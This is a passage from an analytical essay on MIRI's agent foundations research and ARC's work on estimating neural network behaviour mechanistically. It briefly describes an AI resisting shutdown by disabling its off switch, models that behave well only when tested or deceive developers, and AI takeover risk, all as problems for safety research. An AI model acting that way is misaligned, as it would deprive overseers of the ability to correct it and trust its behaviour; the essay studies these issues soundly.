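dollars. If any one trader could make unlimited gains, its share of them would outweigh the others' losses, and the combination would make unlimited gains too. But the algorithm chooses each day's prices against the combination, which can never gain more than a dollar. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. The ten include accurate beliefs about its current beliefs and more trust in its future beliefs than in its present ones. One of the remaining five, growing certain of a general rule as confirming cases accumulate, is impossible for any computable method that is also consistent in the long run.

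The logical induction criterion is probably a natural condition, because so much follows from it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is impressive for the same reason, and Garrabrant and colleagues draw this comparison. A related argument for ordinary probability starts from the premise that rational people should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. To meet this standard literally, they would have to know all of mathematics, because anyone who knew a theorem they didn't could win money from them. The logical induction criterion only requires them to be safe from opponents with limited computing power.

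### Why nobody can use it

As written, the algorithm tries lists of prices one at a time and checks each against every combination of true and false that the statements could take. For 300 statements there are $2^{300}$ such combinations, or about $10^{90}$, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

A faster version can't come with a useful guarantee either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any threshold below a dollar, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above the threshold. One could then find out whether any statement is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price still below a threshold after its deadline. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below a dollar. But Church and Turing showed that no general method can decide whether a statement is a theorem,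 so no program can calculate the deadlines. Someone who looks up today's price has no way to tell how close it is to its final value.

The algorithm also has no way to prioritise questions. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". MIRI compared it to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction, which no computer can run but which MIRI said had led to techniques that work well in practice.

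### The other results

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own statements. In 2013 Christiano, who later founded ARC, and three co-authors showed that such a language can have a symbol for the probabilities of its own statements, as long as the system that assigns those probabilities has only approximate information about them. Let $G$ be the statement "the probability of $G$ is below ½". If the probability were below ½, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is $G$ itself, so the probability of $G$ would be 1, a contradiction. If it were above ½, the system would assign $G$ probability 0, which is also a contradiction. But the probability can be exactly ½, because the system assigns probability 1 to its lying between any lower number and any higher one, but not to its exact value.

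Löbian cooperation concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would rather cooperate than both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Both will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which states that if a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$. Let $P$ be "both programs cooperate". If $P$ is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate itself, which makes $P$ true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit either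 of them, because no sound proof exists that it will cooperate.

The original argument let the programs search for proofs without limit. Andrew Critch of MIRI extended Löb's theorem to programs with bounded resources, in a paper that MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced about a year late.

MIRI's work on corrigibility was about how to build a system that does not resist correction. Suppose a system expects 10 units of value from finishing its task and none if its operators press an off switch. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If the designers give it 12 units for being off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they give it exactly 10, it is indifferent between finishing the task and being off, and won't spend any effort to repair a broken switch or install one in a successor. Soares and three co-authors described this problem in 2015 and showed that the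 obvious proposals failed, but did not solve it.

In 2018, Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, gave the name "embedded agency" to the family of problems facing an agent that is part of the world. One example is a program that must choose between $5 and $10 by proving what would follow from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and so takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the "if" part is false, which in logic makes the whole statement true, so the proof was sound. A good theory would explain what it means for a program to consider an action that it will not take. "Embedded Agency" described this and several related problems, but it was a list of questions with few theorems.

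### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI was unusually thorough for a grant of its size. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned uncertainty about logic and one concerned systems that reason about themselves. MIRI had written up four of the five, and each was read by two of four technical advisors: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and everyone involved on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day.

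They thought the four papers, written by seven people, were together roughly what one might expect of an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done much more. They found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about how a proof-checking program can reason about a system like itself. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

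This verdict covered only part of MIRI's work. The selection favoured newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request, and it left out older work partly because Christiano had collaborated on some of it. Open Philanthropy also set aside a paper MIRI had written for academic readers, about players who learn to predict one another in games. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential and MIRI had not written it up, so no outsider reviewed it. Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews of it after hearing a presentation.

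MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would need far more discussion with its staff than they had time for. They were unimpressed, but the correct prediction does little to support MIRI's case. If reviewers would be unimpressed either way, a bad review is weak evidence against the work, but only long conversations with MIRI could provide strong evidence for it. In the discussion of MIRI's autumn fundraiser, one critic doubted that experts could need so much explanation. He pointed out that some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had worked with MIRI before, and bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable.

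He lost within about a year. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was interested in AI safety and as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisors were still sceptical, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

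Open Philanthropy's yearly support rose two and a half times largely because of one reader, whose opinion is weak evidence either way. A theory with many outside users doesn't depend on any one of them, and when Friedman attacked the Cowles Commission, many other economists could check its theorems. Few readers were both able to judge logical induction and willing to spend the time. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of a conference on reasoning about knowledge.

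### The move away from theory

By then MIRI was already concentrating on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming, which it had taken on in 2017, a year it called transitional. MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders could not judge it. Its leaders were more excited about these projects than about agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale.

This was an odd moment to change direction. After reading Haavelmo's work in 1943, Marschak spent the next few years recruiting people to extend it and gave them a shared problem. MIRI's own researchers had discovered logical induction, and the result had brought in new funding. MIRI hoped it would help with decision theory, reasoning about other possible choices, and learning what people value, but did not build a large group around any of these. It may have been right to judge them unpromising, but hardly anyone tested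 that judgement.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new projects from 2017. Soares wrote that they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main effort. MIRI said it was scaling back these projects, not agent foundations. It decided not to run a fundraiser that winter, so money wasn't the immediate problem.

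MIRI (2020) found theory the most interesting part of its public writing that year. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent with a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the possible states of everything else, and whose cells give the outcomes. One can draw the line between agent and world in different places, and the theory studies how the resulting tables are related. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" for agents that are too small to model their surroundings in full. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the action with the best worst case. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 90%. In the worst case the bet is worth $3 on average, so the agent would prefer a certain $4. Economists had studied this rule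 for single choices since the 1980s, and Kosoy and Appel extended it to agents that keep learning and acting.

In its strategy statement of January 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected after the release of ChatGPT. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting technical alignment. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought that MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term, including theory that drew on its experience with agent foundations.

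Later that year the agent foundations team left. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it run itself under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own funding, but chose to part ways. One staff member said he was glad that agent foundations work existed, but that the leaders as a group did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, but somebody would still have to solve the technical problem during the halt. Several people asked at the time why MIRI would give up a team that had worked on that problem for years.

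MIRI's stated reasons for ending the programme concerned time and the likelihood of success. Nobody had shown that the theory was wrong. The programme had also missed its own target of producing a naturalised AIXI by 2020. The people who had lost confidence in the programme also decided its future, so it had no protection when MIRI changed its mind.

### What the theorists did next

When RIAS broke up, a university took in most of its mathematicians as a group, but no university made MIRI's theorists a similar offer. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE and applied for funding for several former members, but raised relatively little. The researchers mostly went on seeking grants individually.

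They carried on working. At the end of 2024, Garrabrant and five co-authors published a theory of "factored space models". These are meant to handle quantities that are calculated from others, as the temperature of a gas is calculated from the speeds of its molecules. Ordinary causal diagrams cannot easily do this. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat, who had also been at MIRI, proposed a theory of concepts called condensation. It is about when two people who organise the same information efficiently must end up with similar concepts. Demski has written an explanation of it for other researchers.

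Kosoy now directs her own small research group, CORAL. In 2025 she and Appel proved bounds on an infra-Bayesian learner's "regret", meaning how much it loses by not knowing from the start what it could learn. Proving such bounds is standard work in machine learning theory, so people outside alignment have the tools to check and extend the results. This line of research is closer to an established field than any other that began at or around MIRI.

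### Was it a success?

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations around 2024, published the fullest defence of the programme in 2026. He argues that science advances by finding new concepts, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently looks for them. He considers Löbian cooperation and Yudkowsky's decision theory deep, and says a logic professor told him the 2013 result on probability belonged in every logic textbook. He also blames Open Philanthropy for following prestige. In 2017, by his count, it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. He thinks MIRI had earned far more support, since it had recognised the danger of AI years before Open Philanthropy did.

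Recognising a danger early and proving good theorems are different skills, so MIRI's early warning is weak evidence of how much mathematics extra money would have bought. Open Philanthropy had already credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Ngo also concedes that other people haven't yet built on the results in ways that make their depth obvious. The remaining evidence of their depth is the opinion of a few experts, and Ngo admits that he has an interest in the question as a researcher in the field.

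One of Ngo's critics replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that motion, life and computation all looked hopelessly messy before Newton, Darwin and Turing, though he accepted that some subjects have stayed messy. His examples are all subjects where someone found a theory, so they don't show how often such searches succeed. Another participant in the discussion made a better argument, that only a handful of people have ever tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence. Failure by a group of about a dozen over eleven years is weak evidence that nobody can succeed.

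A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a clear success for its time and said its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Others who did the work claim less for it. One, whom the paper on Löbian cooperation credits with its main result, loves the field as mathematics and philosophy but sees little connection to the AI that companies are building now.

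The four tests separate these claims:

| Work | Precise? | Used by outsiders? | Continued after the team closed? | Bears on current AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Yes | By a few theorists | By a few people | Very little so far |
| Löbian cooperation | Yes | By a few game theorists | By a few people | Very little so far |
| Corrigibility | The problem is, but it has no solution | Widely, as a concept | Yes | Yes |
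| Embedded agency | Mostly not | Mainly within alignment research | By former members and allies | Indirectly at most |

Logical induction passes the first test as clearly as anything from Cowles, but outsiders have made less use of it. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, with Demski of MIRI, used a similar idea in a theory of how to choose with limited computing power. This is the second level of theory that Rice and Manheim look for, though it was only partly the work of outsiders. A leading philosophy journal also published work on MIRI's decision theory. Cowles had far more to show at a similar stage, and NASA engineers were using Kalman's filter within about a year.

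It is too early to apply the third test with confidence. The team closed only two years ago, and much of the later work is by the same people, so it does not show that the theory can survive without them.

MIRI's work on corrigibility has been the most influential part of the programme, though it contains the least mathematics. Anthropic, for example, discusses corrigibility by name in the document describing how its Claude models should behave. Developers adopted the term and the question behind it, but they try to produce the behaviour through training because MIRI had no method to offer them. The more exact results are harder to apply. A large neural network does not choose its actions by searching for proofs, and nobody can read its weights the way one program reads another's code in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors doubted that the programme would help with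 deep learning, which ten years later is the basis of all the most capable systems.

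## What is ARC trying to prove, and how far has it got?

ARC studies trained neural networks, which MIRI's theory did not cover. Its researchers want to calculate how a network will behave from the numbers inside it.

Developers normally estimate how often a model does something by running it many times and counting. This method works badly for rare disasters. If a model would cause a catastrophe once in a billion uses, a million tests will almost certainly show none, and the developer can conclude only that the rate is probably below about three in a million. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also behave well in every test.

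The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating that by counting catastrophes would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. This estimate is only right if the conditions really are independent. If the model were deliberately making them hold together, catastrophes could happen one time in a million, a trillion times more often than estimated. ARC therefore needs a reliable way to find such connections inside a model, which is most of the difficulty.

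ARC researcher Michael Winer described the current plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), speaking for himself and not the whole organisation. One algorithm would record the structure that forms in a model during training. A second would use this record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. Nobody would have to read the record, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the model itself.

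ARC wants to watch the training because the finished model may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

### The matching sampling principle

A single neuron is enough to show how calculation can beat counting. Many networks use neurons that compute $\max(0,z)$, so they pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If $z$ follows the standard normal distribution, the neuron's average output is

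$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.399.$$

One could instead draw 10,000 random values of $z$ and average the outputs. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so this average would typically be off by $0.584/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 0.006. Each further decimal place would take a hundred times as many samples, while the formula gives any number of places.

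ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from how the system works, as the formula does, but ARC has no exact definition of the word. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of a model and anything calculated from it, so that no component has to be trusted based on a few examples.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It says that for every type of network $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every setting $\theta$ of the network's parameters there is an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of $\theta$. With the help of $\pi$, the estimator should take no longer (up to a constant factor) than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and be at least as accurate as the average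 of those runs. An obvious way to cheat would be to write the answer into $\pi$. To prevent this, ARC has the network take a question $c$ along with its input $x$, and requires accuracy on average over random questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

$G$ must also be mechanistic, a term nobody has defined. The general principle depends on this condition, because without it $G$ could be sampling itself and the conjecture would be trivial. Individual results don't depend on defining the term, since one can prove or measure whether a particular algorithm beats sampling on a particular kind of network.

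An explanation would be useless if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has another version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm produces the explanation $\pi$ while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute. If both used the same amount, producing the explanation would double the compute needed for training.

### From one neuron to a network

In a network, each neuron receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is usually not normally distributed. Suppose two neurons receive independent standard normal inputs and output $a$ and $b$, and a third neuron receives $a-b$. Each output has a variance of 0.341, so $a-b$ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If $a-b$ were normal, the third neuron's average output would be $\sqrt{0.682}\times0.399\approx0.329$. The true average is 0.282, so the normal estimate is 17% too high. The main reason is that $a-b$ is exactly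 zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a normal distribution.

The same shortcut is much more accurate in wide networks, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normally distributed. If the third neuron received the sum of 128 such differences, the estimate would be about 0.04% too high. Sampling would need around 14 million runs to be as accurate.

Cumulants are numbers that describe the true distribution, including how it differs from a normal one. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure features such as lopsidedness and heavy tails, and are all zero for a normal distribution. Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, uses the cumulants of the network's input to approximate those of the first layer, then uses these to approximate the second layer's,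 and so on to the output. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$ takes longer but is more accurate in a wide enough network.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this to MLPs (plain layered networks of the kind described above) whose weights are random, as they are before training. ARC's algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network from its weights, whereas much of the existing theory of random networks averages over all the weights a network might have had.

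If each layer has $n$ neurons, running the network once takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, so sampling to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is $n$ times fewer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, an $\varepsilon$ no larger than about $1/n$, and neurons that compute polynomials. They expect it to extend to $\max(0,z)$, which isn't a polynomial and which they used in most of their experiments.

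The error analysis also showed the researchers how to make the algorithm work. Two different neurons in a wide layer are only weakly correlated, so a crude approximation of their covariance causes little error. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so applying the same approximation to its variance causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers therefore treated powers of a single neuron's output separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the algorithm could no longer match sampling in wide networks.

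The experiments used networks with up to 256 neurons in each layer, and the researchers used about 17 billion samples to find the right answers. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), their best algorithms were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient, and with eight, they began to do worse than sampling when $K$ reached 4.

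They did especially well on rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated the chance that an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If the true chance is about one in 570,000, that many samples would contain no such event 99% of the time, and otherwise the samples would give an estimate about a hundred times too high. The algorithm's typical error at this level was under 30%, and it continued to beat every alternative the researchers tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than this.

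These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise the code. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

ARC has found similar methods for other random problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible assignments of true and false satisfy a random logical formula. It describes these methods in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

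### Trained networks are much harder

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the high-order cumulants matter less and less. But training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the estimator would need advice about which ones to track.

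In January 2026 ARC released a set of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases. *AlgZoo* discusses three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of the three has ten parameters and takes a list of two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. ARC worked out how it does this and then built a perfect version by hand.

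The perfect version has two memory cells. After reading the first number $x_0$, it stores $\max(0,x_0)$ in the first cell and $\max(0,-x_0)$ in the second. When it reads $x_1$, it replaces the first cell with $\max(0,\,x_1-\text{first}+\text{second})$ and the second with $\max(0,\,\text{first}-\text{second}-x_1)$, using the old values of both. If the list is 3, 5, the cells hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. The first cell is larger, so the network points to the first number, which is the smaller. If the list is 5, 3, the cells end at 0 and 2, so the network points to the second number.

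The trained network does nearly the same thing, but in some cases it gives the two numbers weights that differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal, about once in $2\pi\times2{,}048\approx13{,}000$ lists. ARC derived this error rate from the weights in a few operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have required tens of thousands of lists.

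ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. The method counts the bits of coincidence that the explanation leaves unexplained, with one bit for each check that could equally well have gone the other way. For the ten-parameter network, 14 bits come from the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 from two pairs that agree to within one part in 2,048. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to pick out the network. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

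This analysis went through the network's possible behaviours one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched sampling. It did not succeed with a network of 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of that network's 16 hidden neurons appear to track quantities such as the largest number so far with one position left out. This helps find the second-largest number, which becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but could not work out what most of the trained network's other neurons do. It would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling for the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough.

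| Network | Weights | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Random | About 1,000 times more efficient |
| 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Random | 10 to 100 times more efficient |
| 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Random | Less efficient at the highest order tested |
| 10 parameters | Trained | Much more efficient |
| 32 parameters | Trained | About equal |
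| 432 parameters | Trained | No competitive estimate |

Earlier experiments on small language models were also discouraging. *Low probability estimation*, an ARC talk, reports that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling on rare events but lost to cleverer methods that only ran the models. ARC then moved to simpler networks where it could prove results.

### The no-coincidence principle

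ARC expects trained networks to be explainable because it accepts what the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. This is the belief that if a mathematical calculation gives a result that would be wildly unlikely by chance, there is a reason somebody could find. ARC reasons that if a trained network's behaviour is far from what an estimator for random networks predicts, training must have produced some structure that accounts for the difference.

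Winer illustrates the reasoning with the Liouville function $\lambda(i)$, which is +1 if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, $10=2\times5$ gives +1 and $12=2\times2\times3$ gives −1. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over all numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 with an even number of factors and 480 with an odd number, sampling gives an estimate of $(520-480)/1{,}000=0.04$.

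A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that $\lambda$ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are independent, so its initial estimate is zero. The 1,000 checked values add up to 40. Because of the independence presumption, they don't change the estimate for the remaining values, so the new estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. If $\lambda$ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the true average will be around $1/\sqrt{2^{30}}\approx0.00003$ in size, so the sampling estimate's error is over a thousand times larger than the mechanistic estimate's.

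Winer noted that mathematicians had proved the first presumption but not the second, which he said would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, then still open. A proof found with AI settled that hypothesis in November 2026. It implies that for any $\delta>0$ there is a constant $C$ such that

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda(i)\Big|\le C\,N^{1/2+\delta}\quad\text{for every } N,$$

so the average shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin tosses. This justifies zero as a first guess when $N$ is large. It doesn't justify everything that "uncorrelated" might mean. For example, it doesn't imply that $\lambda(i)$ and $\lambda(i+1)$ agree about half the time, which belongs to a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla.

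The proof also adds little support for the no-coincidence principle, which is about what happens when a simple presumption fails, because here the presumption gave the right answer. The theorem is about prime factors, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find the structure in a trained network.

### What the plan still lacks

Winer acknowledges that ARC does not have a single non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to describe structure and pass it to an estimator. He writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC's best guess is that the description should be a form of compression. The game-playing network AlphaZero, for instance, learned from games against itself, so a short program containing the rules and the training method, plus a random seed, would reproduce all its weights. That program would take a very long time to run, so useful advice might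 also include longer programs that run faster.

Another gap is that ARC's theorems assume inputs from a known mathematical distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of requests that people send to a chatbot. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The two are treated differently because training may have optimised the model to look safe to developers, which is not true of users' requests.

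The single neuron shows that this can work in a simple case. Suppose we have 10,000 values of $z$ and know that they come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but don't know that its mean is 0. Averaging the neuron's outputs still gives an error of about 0.006. If we use the values only to estimate the mean and then calculate the neuron's average output from that estimate, the error falls to 0.005. ARC has spent very little time on harder cases.

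The plan also needs a precise statement of what counts as good or bad behaviour, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. A function that scores outcomes by how good they look to users would reward a model for misleading them. ARC once hoped to address this through mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag a good result that came about in an unusual way. For example, if a model is guarding a diamond, the camera normally shows the diamond because it is safe. The detector should raise an alarm if the camera shows a diamond only because someone tampered with the camera. Winer says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and it is mostly on hold.

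### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to doubt the plan, and published his reasons with ARC's support. His main worry was that some facts have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so ARC must take some facts as given. But if ARC can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, the explanation is useless, because a deceptive model would do the same. Matolcsi saw no way to allow the first kind of assumption while ruling out the second.

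He also doubted that an algorithm could identify which facts to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looked for the best explanation might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to explaining the model's plans.

Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. In chess, for example, it used to consider taking the value of a queen as given, without explaining it. It now thinks an estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the games. Nobody would have to choose which facts to explain, because the explanation would cover all the structure that training produced. The estimator would deal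 with unstructured details by using more computing time on them.

Christiano's answer for facts about the world is to prefer simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple regularity, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires specifying the model. A learning algorithm that prefers simple hypotheses would therefore not adopt the claim about the model as a basic fact about its data.

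This is a good answer to where to draw the line, but so far it is only an argument. ARC can't test it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and it can't yet do that for any but the tiniest networks. The new plan also makes the first step harder, because ARC can no longer set an awkward fact aside as unexplainable.

Matolcsi also objected to the no-coincidence principle itself, citing the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could find no simple reason for it. The principle therefore more or less committed ARC to believing either that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed a simple argument, which he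 considered an awkward foundation for an alignment plan.

He also named a result that would change his mind. He would be "extremely impressed" by one method that explained several small networks doing different tasks. ARC's collection of tiny networks covers four families of tasks, so it could serve as a test of such a method.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other, which he considers much riskier, is that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable.

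His argument for the second bet is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds much more complicated patterns, so perhaps a similar search could find their explanations. Proofs can take a long time, though. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the proof took 167 years. But ARC needs only a convincing heuristic reason, and mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis long before they had a proof.

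Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success, while Matolcsi put it at about zero. Matolcsi admitted that, given the stakes, he would have felt obliged to stay at ARC if his estimate had been any higher, so it partly reflects his decision about what to work on. Neither man calculated his estimate from a record of similar projects.

Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might, counting smaller benefits, reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also expects that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by some time in 2027. MIRI's programme never had such a clear test. ARC is still a long way from passing this one, and Christiano wrote in the discussion of his post that it "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks".

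### Other teams have given up on complete explanations

The AI companies' interpretability teams, which study what happens inside models, were becoming less ambitious while ARC was becoming more so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. This proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need other ways to monitor them. Another is that the company needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

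These decisions are some evidence against ARC, because teams with far better access to the most capable models found complete explanation too hard. The evidence isn't strong, since those teams wanted explanations that people could understand. ARC would accept an explanation with a trillion parameters that no human could read, as long as an algorithm could use it to predict the model's behaviour. This removes one obstacle, but ARC still has to find all the structure that training produced, and its standard of completeness is stricter.

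The decisions also strengthen the case for doing such work at an independent institute. Anthropic's reasons come largely from the models it is training and releasing now. ARC has no models to release, so it can work for years on networks with a few hundred parameters.

### How ARC does on the four tests

ARC's theorem about random networks is precise, and other people can check the proof and run the published code. The matching sampling principle is less precise because the word "mechanistic" is vague, and ARC's work on anomaly detection is neither precise nor checkable.

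Few outsiders use ARC's results so far. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of alignment research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the agenda full time. It lists one paper by John Dunbar that builds on ARC's version of the no-coincidence principle. But outsiders were already interested in the underlying problem. Wu and colleagues trace their method to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, and several later groups wanted to calculate how uncertainty about a network's input affects its output. These groups could use ARC's algorithm without caring about alignment, much as NASA used Kalman's filter. ARC is running a public contest to improve the algorithm.

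The paper on random networks appeared only in May 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the theory will outlast ARC. The programme seems to depend less on its founder than some earlier ones did. ARC formulated the matching sampling principle in 2025, before Christiano returned to run the institute, although he co-wrote the 2026 paper.

ARC's work is closer to current AI than logical induction is, because it deals with neural networks and their training. But the theorem covers only networks with random weights and a simple architecture, and developers have no use for untrained networks. The most useful next result would be an automatic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network, because it would show that ARC can handle learned structure that its researchers had not already worked out by hand.

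## How much does stable funding explain?

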